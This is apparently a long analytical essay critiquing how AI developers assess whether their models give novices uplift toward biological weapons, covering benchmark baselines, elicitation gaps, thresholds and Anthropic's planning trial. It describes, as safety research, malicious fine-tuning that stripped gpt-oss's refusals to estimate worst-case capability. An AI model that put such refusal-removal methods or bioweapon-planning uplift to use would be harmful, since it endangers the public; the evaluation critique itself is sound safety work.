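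Cloning Scenarios, also from FutureHouse, was the only test with a clear gap between o1-preview and the experts. It asks about the results of multi-step DNA experiments, and o1-preview scored roughly halfway between guessing (20%) and the experts (60%). The second premise mostly holds. The test has only 33 questions, so the uncertainty is wide, from about 25% to 56%. Even the top of that range is below the experts' score.

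The first premise does not hold here, because a model could fail the test and still be a good tutor. FutureHouse designed the test to measure whether a model could assist professional biologists, and a single question can take an expert up to an hour. Some biological threats don't involve this kind of work at all. The experts also had DNA software, which o1-preview lacked, and they could split a problem into parts. Righetti suggested that a novice working with o1-preview might do better than the model alone. He pointed to the GPT-4o trial. As he read OpenAI's charts, novices scored 20–30% with the internet and 50–70% with GPT-4o, while GPT-4o alone seemed to score near zero on questions of the same kind. He acknowledged that OpenAI may have changed the questions or the marking between those two results.

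His point about software has less support. The US AI Safety Institute later gave o1-preview and other models DNA tools and saw no clear effect on the cloning test. He also found it suspicious that four of the five models in OpenAI's chart scored exactly 39.4%, which is 13 correct answers out of 33. With so few questions, each answer is worth about three percentage points, so matching scores are less surprising.

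Other results in the same system card are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's conclusion about laboratory skills. OpenAI had 44 biologists compare written answers by its models with answers by human experts. The biologists judged o1-preview's answer easier to carry out successfully in a laboratory 74% of the time, although the experts' answers came from the three best that OpenAI had collected for each question. Six other biologists used the model for a week, and all of them found it significantly more useful than the internet alone. Because these were experts judging text, the results don't show that a beginner would succeed, but they suggest that the model could write the kind of instructions a beginner would need.

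OpenAI could point to one set of clear failures, in which its models mostly couldn't operate biological software or complete online laboratory errands by themselves. But a novice can use a website without help, so a model that can't use one could still be useful to him.

Righetti said he couldn't tell from the published tests whether o1-preview met the definition of High, and he doubted that OpenAI could either. He did not claim that the Medium rating was wrong. He credited the company with defining its risk levels, raising the rating from Low to Medium and starting work on laboratory studies. He also said that he could criticize the tests only because OpenAI had published so much about them, and that other companies published much less.

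### What the missing baselines showed

OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024), published three months after the o1-preview card and covering the full version of the model, supplied most of what Righetti had found missing. The median expert scored 57% on the tacit-knowledge test, and every model OpenAI tested scored higher. The models still fell below the "consensus" score of 80%, which OpenAI calculated by taking the experts' most common answer to each question. So o1-preview had done better than the typical specialist on a test that OpenAI had presented as an early sign of laboratory ability without giving an expert score.

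The consensus score is hard to match because pooling answers cancels out individual mistakes. If nine people each get 57% of yes-or-no questions right, independently of one another, their majority vote will be right about 67% of the time. The gain is usually larger when the wrong votes are spread over several options. A tutor can help a novice without knowing as much as a panel of specialists.

OpenAI also replaced the multiple-choice version of ProtocolQA with one in which the model writes its own answer, and recruited 19 scientists with doctorates to set a baseline. All the models scored below the experts' median of 42%. OpenAI no longer listed Cloning Scenarios, and it added BioLP-bench, another test of finding mistakes in lab procedures, on which o1-preview scored 36% and experts averaged 38.4%. OpenAI described its models as slightly underperforming the experts.

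The new version of ProtocolQA is more realistic, and the models no longer pass it. But a harder test weakens the first premise, because more of the models that could help a novice will fail. The comparison with experts also becomes less useful. A model that troubleshoots nearly as well as the median scientist with a doctorate is much better at it than a beginner, and novice uplift depends on that gap. OpenAI published no novice scores for any of these tests, so readers could see that the models were a little worse than specialists but not how much better they were than the novices the High threshold concerns.

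OpenAI's December system card still lacked a human baseline for one test. On 350 virology troubleshooting questions from SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, o1 scored 59%, which OpenAI described only as an 18-point improvement on GPT-4o. The following April, in the system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI gave the average human score as 40%, which GPT-4o had already passed and o1 had beaten by 19 points. Readers of the December card could see that o1 was better than the previous model, but not that it scored well above the human average.

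Despite the new scores, OpenAI repeated its sentence about laboratory skills word for word in the o1 card.

### A model "on the cusp"

OpenAI had dropped the sentence by February 2025. In the system card for deep research, a version of o3 built to search the web, it wrote that several biology tests indicated its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known threats. It expected its models to cross the threshold soon and said it was investing more in safeguards. The o3 card repeated this in April, with the rating still below High.

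This summary was much franker, but when a company says a model is close to a line, readers will want to know where the line is and how the company can tell the model hasn't crossed it. Stein-Perlman argued in his June 2025 post on AI Lab Watch that OpenAI had explained neither. By his account, o3 did well on the first of the four biology tests and matched or substantially beat the experts on the other three.

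He was right about two of those three, but the ProtocolQA results were less clear-cut:

| Test for o3 | Human score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Long written questions | Not given in the card | Version without refusals above 20% at every stage |
| Virology troubleshooting | Average 40% | All models above it |
| ProtocolQA, written answers | Median 42%, consensus 54% | Only the version with web access and no refusals beat the median, and none reached the consensus |
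| Tacit knowledge | 80th percentile 63%, consensus 80% | o3 above the first and below the second |

On ProtocolQA, o3 matched the experts only when its strongest version was compared with the median scientist. That comparison is defensible, since someone with bad intentions would want the strongest version, but Stein-Perlman didn't mention that the other versions fell short.

His case on the long questions is stronger than he knew. OpenAI reported that o3 passed 20% at every stage but didn't say why 20% mattered. Four months later, an OpenAI paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), gave 20% as the approximate score of human experts. The same paper describes the 54% on ProtocolQA as the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, but the o3 card had called it the consensus. These are different quantities, and a reader can't tell which is the right measure of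 "expert level".

So o3, at least in its strongest version, was at or above the level of an individual expert on every test. With results like that, the rule-out argument can't show that the model was below High. OpenAI may have had other reasons for that conclusion, but it didn't publish them. Its new policy, which took effect with that release, called for indicative thresholds, but the biology section of the o3 card doesn't include any.

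Google DeepMind gave a shorter explanation for Gemini 2.5 Pro, writing that the model did not yet "consistently or completely enable progress through key bottleneck stages". Stein-Perlman complained that nobody could tell whether Google thought the model was weaker than an expert, or thought it would be safe even if it were stronger. Google's wording could also describe a model that gets a novice past most of the difficult stages most of the time. Help doesn't have to be consistent or complete to reach Google's critical level, which depends on whether the help adds to expected harm on a severe scale.

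In May 2025, Anthropic released two models at once and switched on its ASL-3 safeguards only for the larger one, Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer clearly rule out the risk. It said the smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, remained below the thresholds of concern, and repeatedly observed that it was less capable than Opus 4. As Stein-Perlman pointed out, being less capable than Opus 4 doesn't show that Sonnet 4 lacked the dangerous ability. Opus 4 might have had that ability, and a somewhat weaker model could have it too. Unlike the other two companies, Anthropic published numerical thresholds for many of its tests, though Stein-Perlman considered some of them far too high.

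Under the rule-out argument, a developer whose model passes the tests should do what Anthropic did with Opus 4. Anthropic's tests could no longer support a claim that the model was safe, so the company stopped making that claim and chose a precautionary classification.

### Benchmarks that models have outgrown

The difficulty extends beyond one company's choice of tests. A few days after Stein-Perlman's post, Ho and Berg (2025) of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, reviewed eight developers' biological testing in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. They found that automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The most common were three publicly described sets: SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, parts of FutureHouse's LAB-Bench (the source of ProtocolQA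 and Cloning Scenarios) and the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge.

Models had scored so close to the maximum on the last two that further progress would barely show. In early 2023, most systems scored below human experts on the common biology benchmarks. Two years later, the leading ones scored clearly above them. Ho and Berg concluded that a poor score on these tests is a good sign that a model adds little risk, while a good score is highly ambiguous. By the same rule-out argument, the most widely used tests could no longer show that the leading models were low-risk.

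They also thought that the tests varied a great deal in quality. The Proxy questions often resembled a science quiz. ProtocolQA relies on artificial mistakes in public procedures, but an attacker could simply look up the correct version, so it isn't obvious that a model needs this skill in order to help one. That is a problem for Righetti's view of ProtocolQA as a reasonable rule-out test, since a model could fail it and still be useful. (Ho and Berg thank him for comments on their article.)

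The virology test is the hardest of the three and the most relevant, because its questions cover practical knowledge that isn't on the internet. Virologists with web access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while o3 had the highest score at the time, 43.8%. Anthropic called the test saturated because its models had outscored the experts. Ho and Berg objected that 43.8% is far from full marks. They are right if the test is used to track progress, but Anthropic had a point about safety, because the test can't rule out danger once a model beats the specialists.

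Tests that seem to measure the same thing can also produce different results. The original Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored 48% and 53% on ProtocolQA, but 7.1% and 17% on BioLP-bench. BioLP-bench may be harder, since experts also score about half as high on it, but that wouldn't explain why the gap between the two models is so much larger there. A developer that relied on one benchmark of laboratory troubleshooting could reach a conclusion that another, equally sensible one would not support.

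Ho and Berg thought the existing tests neither gave strong evidence that AI models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons nor ruled it out, so they largely agreed with Anthropic's decision on Opus 4. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review by a large international group of experts, had reached a similar view in January, warning that rapid gains on such benchmarks made large-scale risks from near-future models increasingly hard to rule out.

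### The argument from laboratory skill

A defender of the low ratings can accept all of this and reply that laboratory work depends less on what written tests measure than on tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing and find hard to put into words. A model can't do a novice's pipetting or notice that a culture looks wrong. On this view, a model could score 100% on every written test and still leave a beginner unable to make anything, which is roughly what OpenAI claimed in its sentence about hands-on skills.

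Some independent researchers held a similar view at the time. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) concluded that publicly available models did not meaningfully increase the risk of an attack compared with internet access. Information is only one step in an attack, which also requires someone to make and release something physical. Ho and Berg add that an attacker needs a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to acquire without attracting attention.

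The argument is plausible, but it changes what the rating is based on. If text can't convey the skills that matter, written tests can't show whether a model is safe or dangerous. The rating then depends entirely on the claim that laboratory skill is a barrier, and in September 2024 OpenAI had no laboratory results to support it. The company's own testing also relied on the assumption that some tacit knowledge can be written down. OpenAI described the troubleshooting questions in the Gryphon set as having answers "known only to people who have tried the protocol themselves", and its models answered more of the set correctly than most experts did.

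Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper from the RAND Corporation, attack the claim directly. They say that safety assessments which lean on tacit knowledge may create a false sense of security. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. People without scientific training have completed complicated technical projects from written sources. Their main case is the Norwegian extremist who built a bomb in 2011 after teaching himself the chemistry online.
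2. That work was more complex than the laboratory manipulations involved in working with animal viruses.
3. What people call tacit knowledge breaks down into smaller abilities, such as obtaining materials, choosing between methods and fixing problems, and a language model can describe these in words.
4. Three models from 2024 (Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) gave accurate guidance when the researchers asked them how to recreate a live virus.
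5. So models can already guide motivated people towards a biological weapon, and existing assessments underestimate the risk.

The Norwegian case shows that a determined amateur can succeed, so formal training is not indispensable. It doesn't show how often amateurs succeed, because few case studies cover those who gave up or injured themselves. The case also concerns chemistry, and the comparison with virology in the second premise is the researchers' own judgment.

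A more awkward problem is that the bomber succeeded without AI. If tacit knowledge is a weak barrier even for someone with only a web browser, then more people could already make a weapon without AI, and the model's own contribution might be smaller than the paper suggests. Brent and McKelvey can answer that a model that tutored people patiently would help more of them succeed, because few would persist as he did. That claim about uplift is likely true, but the case of one person who had no model can't provide evidence for it.

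The dialogues with the three models have the same limitation as the tests the paper criticizes. The researchers judged the text to be accurate, but no novice tried to follow it. They also asked the questions themselves, and knowing what to ask is part of what a novice lacks.

Some of the disagreement is about definitions. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a University of Virginia blog post on the paper, explains that knowledge stops being tacit once someone can express it. By that definition no chatbot could supply tacit knowledge, and OpenAI's sentence would be true of any model, however capable. It is more useful to ask how much of the work can't be written down and how much is just missing from published papers. Ho and Berg suspected that sceptics overrate the physical part, because virologists don't usually treat it as a much bigger obstacle than the others. They thought only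 laboratory trials with real participants could settle the question, and that even these could mislead by making the task too simple or giving people less time than an attacker would take.

The evidence public in September 2024 justified saying that a lack of laboratory skills *might* prevent novices from using the model's advice. But OpenAI's o1-preview card stated as a finding that the models "cannot replace" those skills. The card therefore understated the risk, mainly by being too certain. OpenAI knew that its laboratory tests were unfinished, and only those tests could have supported its conclusion.

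### How the companies responded

Neither critic seems to have received a public reply from the companies. Nobody who commented on the AI Lab Watch post on the forum LessWrong identified themselves as an employee of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. One commenter defended the high bar that Anthropic set. He argued that current tests don't require a model to remember a long project or learn as it goes, and he thought this caused most of the gap between benchmark scores and real usefulness. If he is right, strong scores should worry people less than Stein-Perlman suggests. But he couldn't see why Opus 4 would then be dangerous when Sonnet 4 was not, and he agreed that Anthropic should have explained itself.

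In the same thread, Stein-Perlman wrote that he didn't expect test results to affect the companies' safeguards or release decisions much in practice. They do seem to have affected safeguards in at least one case. Less than three weeks earlier, Anthropic had switched on ASL-3 for Opus 4, citing improvements in weapons-related knowledge and ability.

OpenAI did change its practice, and by August 2025 it was publishing a human score for most of its biology tests. It had also written new troubleshooting questions based on procedures its experts had carried out themselves, focusing on physical steps that don't appear online. The questions were an attempt to test, though still in writing, the skills it had earlier said a model couldn't replace. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), for two models whose weights anyone can download, shows that every model compared on the Gryphon test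 beat the 80th-percentile expert but none reached the expert consensus.

By the time it released GPT-Rosalind-6, OpenAI was also comparing its scores with indicative thresholds. This addresses much of Stein-Perlman's complaint about the company, since it shows what result OpenAI would find worrying. An indicative threshold of 80% still needs a justification, because without one nobody can tell whether a model that scores 75% is harmless or close to dangerous.

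The question of whether a model can help novices is now less pressing for OpenAI's most capable models, because the company already treats them as High. OpenAI now has to rule out the Critical level by showing that a model can't enable an expert to develop a dangerous new threat. It is harder to write a simple test for that, because nobody can mark a novel design against an answer key. For o1, OpenAI asked specialists from Signature Science, a national-security contractor, to seek the model's help with novel threats in 34 scenarios. They rated 22 scenarios Medium and 12 Low, and found no significant uplift in designing anything both new and feasible. The exercise addressed the Critical-level question directly, but the result rests on the specialists' judgment, and outsiders have no baseline to check it against.

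## Tests that may measure less than a model can do

The dispute so far has been about what the scores mean, but a score can also be too low if the testers didn't bring out the model's full ability. A system card can then report every score accurately and still describe a weaker model than the one people will use.

The o1 card has this problem too, and its conclusion is also worded too strongly. OpenAI called its tests "a lower bound for potential risks", because more prompting, further training or weeks of use might bring out abilities that the tests had missed. Three pages later, it stated without qualification that its models "do not enable non-experts to create biological threats". A lower bound on a model's ability can show that the model is dangerous, but showing that it is safe requires an upper bound.

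### How a score comes out too low

A company about to release a model can get a biology score quickly by testing the latest saved copy, asking each question once, marking refusals as wrong and publishing the percentage of correct answers. None of this is dishonest, but each of the first three steps can lower the score.

Developers sometimes test a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved before training ends, so the released model may be better. Most of o1-preview's published scores came from a near-final copy. The final version scored about eight points higher on ProtocolQA, though the test has only 108 questions, so some of that could be luck. OpenAI also tested a near-final copy of o1 and warned that the released model's scores might differ.

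Refusals can lower scores much more. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two open-weight models it released in August 2025, scored about zero on long written questions about biological threats because it always refused, while human experts scored around 20%. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* reports that a copy OpenAI had trained further, partly to stop it refusing, beat the experts. An attacker who gets past the refusals would have something like the retrained model.

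*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) found that companies rarely test a model both with and without its safety training. A companion summary, *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, called OpenAI's o1 report the most transparent on this point. OpenAI has since gone further with GPT-Rosalind-6 by adding a second score that counts refusals as correct. That score should err toward overestimating what the model can do, which is safer than underestimating it.

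A model can also score badly because it lacks tools that a real user would have. The US and UK AI safety institutes tested o1 before its release and published a summary, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, two weeks after the release. The model did about as well as the best comparison models on multiple-choice biology research questions. Its scores rose, especially on DNA and protein sequencing tasks, when the US testers gave it bioinformatics software. The UK institute did not publish its biology findings.

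The copy of o1 that the institutes received had trouble calling tools and formatting its answers. They adjusted their prompts and gave the model simple ways to recover from errors, but said that their time was limited and that a better-optimized version might score higher on many tests. Outside testers therefore don't necessarily draw out more of a model's ability than its developer does.

Some of OpenAI's own results seem to show the same problem. On one online laboratory task in the o1 system card, o1-preview succeeded every time with its safety training and never without it. On another, the older GPT-4 Turbo succeeded every time, GPT-4o one time in ten and o1 never, all with the same browsing software. Safety training doesn't normally teach a model to do such tasks, and a newer model isn't usually so much worse than an older one. The scores probably depended heavily on how well each model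 worked with the testing set-up, which weakens the evidence from the one group of clear failures that OpenAI could cite.

A test may also understate what a model can do if it allows too few attempts. A model that completes a task 10% of the time has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10) of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries. How much this matters depends on whether the user can recognise the success. Someone running a computer program can see whether it works, but a beginner with ten different diagnoses of a failed experiment can't easily tell which one is right. For question sets, testers can instead use the model's most common answer across several attempts, as OpenAI did for GPT-Rosalind-6. When OpenAI tried this on gpt-oss, the scores on two biology tests didn't improve.

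The most expensive step is fine-tuning, in which the company trains the finished model further to be good at the dangerous task itself. Most of the argument has been about this step.

No published estimate shows how much these shortcuts together would lower a biology score, but examples from other fields suggest that the effect can be very large. Stein-Perlman collected several on AI Lab Watch. Other researchers reran some of Meta's cybersecurity tests with better elicitation, and the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Anthropic got 0.21 from one of its models on a set of AI research tasks where METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, had got 0.51. Google DeepMind rescored its only test of this kind to allow several attempts, and the result rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72. Stein-Perlman admits that he cherry-picked these cases. He doesn't think Meta's model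 was dangerous, but he argues that Meta's tests couldn't have shown it was safe.

### Days instead of months

On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary on Investing.com, says that the newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, and that testing had become less thorough and had fewer resources. GPT-4 had six months of testing. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* says testers had days for o3, which OpenAI released later that April.

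Windows Central repeats a source's account that some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months of testing. If that is right, a test lasting a few days would have missed them, and even an accurate report of that test would have left them out.

OpenAI responded that it had become more efficient, pointing to automated tests. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. A former technical employee had called it bad practice to test checkpoints instead of the released models, but OpenAI said the two are nearly identical. As reported, OpenAI defended the shorter schedule and did not deny it.

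The defence is reasonable for question sets, which a computer can run overnight. It is much weaker for the slower methods that are most relevant to novices, because automation doesn't give experts more weeks with a model or shorten a laboratory trial. Automation doesn't obviously help with fine-tuning either, which needs specially prepared data as well as computing time.

The Financial Times also accused OpenAI of neglecting fine-tuning. The first version of the company's safety framework called for testing copies of a model fine-tuned for dangerous abilities, but the newspaper reported that OpenAI had done this only in a limited way, with older and less capable models. The Decoder notes that the safety report for o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, mentioned a fine-tuned GPT-4o solving one biological task but gave no such result for any newer model. The o1 card is consistent with this account.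 Its biology section labels only GPT-4o as fine-tuned, on three laboratory tasks, one of which it completed in 10% of attempts. OpenAI states in the card that it used "custom model training" where relevant, but not which biology scores came from it.

Adler had made the same complaint from public documents, in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*. He wrote that OpenAI was the only company to have promised tests of task-specific versions, which he called laudable, and that he couldn't tell from its reports whether it was keeping the promise. His argument is roughly this:

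1. Training a model specially for a dangerous task, such as designing a novel weapon, may make it much better at that task.
2. Companies mostly don't build and test such versions.
3. So they underestimate the risks that their models could pose.

The conclusion depends on who could build the specialised version. Customers who use a model only through the company's website normally can't retrain it, so for closed models this test measures a danger that arises mostly if someone steals the weights or the company builds the specialised version itself. Replying to a commenter, Adler conceded that the most capable version of a model usually doesn't exist yet on release day, but said companies sometimes do have specialised versions in-house and don't seem to test those either.

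Another commenter, who said he had helped start this kind of testing in 2022, recalled warning then that it would be "worse than useless" without fine-tuning. That is a fair warning about low scores, but it is too strong overall, since a high score from a weakly elicited model is still good evidence of danger.

Days after the newspaper's story, OpenAI published the 2025 framework, which according to Adler no longer required tests of fine-tuned models. "OpenAI is quietly reducing its safety commitments," he wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2025). When the newsletter Obsolete asked OpenAI about the cuts in testing time, a spokesperson pointed to the updated framework, which did little to answer concerns about fine-tuning. The Decoder reported a more direct answer, in which OpenAI said that no standard requires fine-tuning and that it follows best practices and documents them openly.

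### The worst-case study of gpt-oss

Four months later OpenAI did run and publish such tests for gpt-oss. The case for them was strongest for this model because anyone can download and retrain it, and OpenAI can't withdraw it afterwards. OpenAI's researchers therefore assumed an attacker with technical skill, good data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They took this attacker's role themselves, using the company's own training methods, which few outsiders could match.

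They first rewarded the model for answering requests it would have refused, which took refusals to nearly zero without hurting its general ability. They then trained it on biology tasks while it used a web browser. This is how the result compared with people and with o3, which OpenAI had rated below High:

| Test | Human score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss | Compared with o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long written questions | About 20% | Above | Worse |
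| Virology troubleshooting | Average 40% | Above | Worse |
| Tacit knowledge | 80th percentile 63%, consensus 80% | Between the two | One point better |
| ProtocolQA, written answers | Median 42% | Below | Worse |
| TroubleshootingBench | 80th percentile 36.4% | Below | Worse |

OpenAI built TroubleshootingBench from procedures its experts had carried out themselves. On four further tests, from SecureBio, the fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3 on average, and three to five points above DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, with web browsing. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High capability even after this fine-tuning. The company also judged that releasing gpt-oss would add little to what other open models already offered.

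The comparison with other open models, if anything, overstated gpt-oss's relative capability, because OpenAI didn't fine-tune the other models. The conclusion that gpt-oss is below High has weaker support. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) bases it partly on the model's weakness at finding faults in complex procedures, and the study relies on the comparison with o3. If o3 is below High, and the fine-tuned gpt-oss is no better than o3, then gpt-oss is below High too. But OpenAI had never properly justified o3's own rating. The o3 in the comparison had its refusals removed but didn't get the extra biology training, so the study can't show how capable o3 would be after the same treatment, which is the question Adler had been asking about closed models.

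OpenAI had some relevant evidence. The model card mentions benchmarks that OpenAI had run on a maliciously fine-tuned version of o4-mini, a smaller closed model, and shown to outside reviewers.

Those reviewers were METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, an academic. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as highly urgent. OpenAI added training data on faulty procedures, updated an old virology test and created TroubleshootingBench. METR, which later published its own account (METR, 2025), made 17 of the recommendations, seven of them about elicitation. It concentrated on ProtocolQA because o3 had beaten the experts on the other three biology tests, so ProtocolQA seemed especially important to whether a model would count as High.

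OpenAI turned down three of the urgent requests. One was to let the model make several attempts at every test and keep the best, which OpenAI thought would add little. Another was to use an open model wherever a closed one refused, and OpenAI replied that closed models rarely refused on these tests. The third was to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, saying that it gave a unique safety signal and that removing it would leave a major gap.

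Keeping the test was defensible, but it left the case for a low rating heavily dependent on a benchmark whose value at least one reviewer doubted. TroubleshootingBench gives some independent support, but it has only 52 scored questions, so chance alone could move a score near the 36.4% line by about 13 points either way. That line is also based on only 12 experts.

ProtocolQA also shows that elicitation can overstate a model's ability. In April the strongest version of o3, with web access, beat the median expert. By August OpenAI had rerun o3 with certain websites blocked, to stop models from looking up the original procedures, and every model scored below the median expert. Part of the earlier score probably came from copying. It is less clear whether blocking the sites makes the test more accurate, since a real attacker could visit them too.

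The researchers acknowledged that their training data were small and incomplete, their tools were basic, and they couldn't restore knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out before training, though more extensive retraining might. They also warned against judging open models only by what each one adds, because a series of small increases could bring the whole field to High without any one release appearing responsible.

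### Greenblatt's estimate

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, guessed in *Thoughts on CBRN/bio results for the new OpenAI open-weight model (GPT-oss-120b)* that gpt-oss had about a 25% chance of meeting the definition of High in retrospect, and o3 about 35%. He thought the graphs presented the results fairly and the choice of outside experts was reasonable. He described the elicitation as a reasonable job for low or moderate effort, but he didn't accept that the tests ruled out High.

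If gpt-oss is no more capable than o3, it can be High only if o3 is too. His two estimates then imply that, if o3 is High, gpt-oss has about a 70% chance of being High (25 divided by 35). Most of his doubt is therefore about whether o3 is High, and better fine-tuning of gpt-oss would not have removed that doubt.

Greenblatt still thought OpenAI's rating was more likely than not correct. He tentatively supported the release, partly because open models help safety research, although his rough personal guess was that it would cause about 2,000 additional bioterrorism deaths in expectation. An expected value can be large even when a catastrophe is very unlikely. His estimate illustrates that releasing a model can carry a large expected harm even when the company correctly rates it as *probably* below a threshold. OpenAI's card gave the committee's conclusion without any probability.

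Some replies to Greenblatt's post argued that he was too worried. One commenter said that gpt-oss did much worse on unusual or private tests than on well-known ones, and that it made things up so often that it posed almost no risk. If its developers had tuned it towards familiar benchmarks, its scores could overstate what it can do for a real user, however thorough the elicitation. Greenblatt called this plausible and said he had looked only at the published tests. Another commenter, who had laboratory experience, raised the common objection that written tests don't measure most hands-on skill, and thought they couldn't settle the question either way.

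## Thresholds set above what the model was found to do

However good its elicitation, a developer still has to compare the score with some line, and it draws that line itself. Critics who distrust the lines argue roughly like this:

1. The developer chooses its own threshold.
2. Crossing the threshold is costly.
3. The threshold is higher than the result the developer measured.
4. So the low rating reflects the choice of threshold and not the risk.

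The first two premises are true of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The third is true almost whenever a company gives a model a low rating, even if the model is harmless, so it isn't enough to support the argument by itself. The critic also has to show that a developer considering only risk would have set the threshold lower.

Outsiders can't see how a company chose its threshold, but they can look for signs that the choice was reasoned. A developer with a reasoned threshold sets it before seeing the results and can explain how a score at that level translates into expected harm. Some possible model must also be able to reach the threshold, because otherwise every model would get the same result. Timing is the hardest of these to check, because developers usually publish the threshold and the result in the same system card, so readers have to trust that the threshold came first.

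### Anthropic's planning trial

The best case for testing the charge is an uplift trial that Anthropic ran for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which it released in May 2025. Such trials were rare. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), a nonprofit's comparison of seven developers, lists one only for Anthropic. (OpenAI had run two in 2024 on older models, so the comparison presumably covers only recent releases.)

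Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources. The others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. Anthropic says it wanted to involve real people and to compare the model with the most accessible alternative, the internet.

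Anthropic also published two lines, which it said came from its threat analysis. If the model multiplied people's scores by 2.8 or less, the risk would stay acceptable. If it multiplied them by 5 or more, it would create significant additional risk. The last two rows of this table show what those lines meant for a group using Claude, given how the internet-only group did:

| | Average score | Multiple of the internet-only score |
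|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 | 1 |
| With Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 |
| With Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 |
| Lower line | 70% | 2.8 |
| Upper line | 125% | 5 |

No group could have reached the upper line. Even if everyone with Claude had written a perfect plan, their average of 100% would have been only four times the internet-only score. Anthropic's alternative upper line was a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means a gain of 80 percentage points, as it seems to, a group would have needed to average 105%. Either line is reachable only if the internet-only group averages 20% or less.

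The threshold has a fairly innocent explanation. Anthropic seems to have worked out the factor of five for real attacks. It wrote that it adopted a similar figure for the written trial to be conservative, because a written plan is a much weaker test than a real attempt. An amateur's real chance of success is tiny and could rise fivefold, but a score of 25% can't. Multiples also depend heavily on how hard the task is. If the internet-only group had scored 10% and Opus 4 had added the same 38 points, the multiple would have been 4.8 instead of 2.5. Still, the problem was obvious once the scores came in, and Anthropic didn't mention it in the system card.

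The lower threshold mattered more for safeguards, and a model could reach it. Opus 4 scored 2.53, which counted as acceptable under Anthropic's own rule. Anthropic decided that this was "sufficiently close" to the threshold that it could not rule out the danger, and released the model with ASL-3 safeguards. On this test, Anthropic was more cautious than its threshold required, which is the opposite of what the accusation would lead readers to expect.

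Sonnet 4 was well under the lower line, and Anthropic released it without the stronger safeguards. But the margin is uncertain because Anthropic doesn't explain its ± figures in the text. If they are 95% confidence intervals, the true multiple for Sonnet 4 could be between about 0.9 and 3.0, a range that includes the line. If they are standard deviations, the range is about 1.2 to 2.5, which is entirely below the line. The Sonnet 4 group also used an earlier version of the model that Anthropic thought was probably less capable. The company planned more testing but didn't expect it to change the decision.

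### Two "absurd" thresholds

Stein-Perlman wrote in June 2025 that Anthropic's thresholds were "absurd" for two tests, the planning trial and a set of 33 questions that Deloitte staff had written about biological weapons. His post on AI Lab Watch gives no reasons and refers readers to another of his websites. The planning trial's upper threshold was unreachable, which would be enough to justify his criticism of that test.

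Anthropic collected answers to the 33 questions from novices with science degrees, people with degrees in the field and specialists with doctorates, and outside experts graded the model against them. Anthropic would consider the threshold reached if the model matched or beat the specialists on 27 questions. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 each beat the specialists on 17, which Anthropic described as "well below the threshold of concern".

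A score of 17 out of 33 is about what one would expect from a model that knew as much as the specialists. If each question were a toss-up, the model would win 16 or 17 on average, and it would win at least 27 about once in 6,000 tries. (Ties would make 27 easier to reach, since they also count.) Anthropic treated the model in this test as a stand-in for a novice with AI help. The company's threshold therefore required the assisted novice to do at least as well as people with doctorates on four questions in five, though a novice who only equaled them overall would already have gained an enormous amount.

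Anthropic had the novices' answers and could have reported how far the model outscored them. It did say the scoring was unreliable because people graded the answers. That is a good reason to give the result little weight, including when a low score is used as reassurance.

The commenter who defended Anthropic's high threshold on the AI Lab Watch post thought it made sense if current tests are basically worthless as measures of ability. But if a test is worthless, failing it doesn't show that a model is safe, and raising the threshold doesn't change that.

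Most of the other lines in the system card were within reach, and Sonnet 4 was not clearly below them:

| Test | Anthropic's line | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long virology task 1 | Below 50% rules the danger out, above 80% rules it in | 83% | 55% |
| Long virology task 2 | The same | 72% | 63.5% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Expert average, 22.1% | Above | Above |
| LAB-Bench, four parts | Human level on all four | Reached on three | Close to human level |

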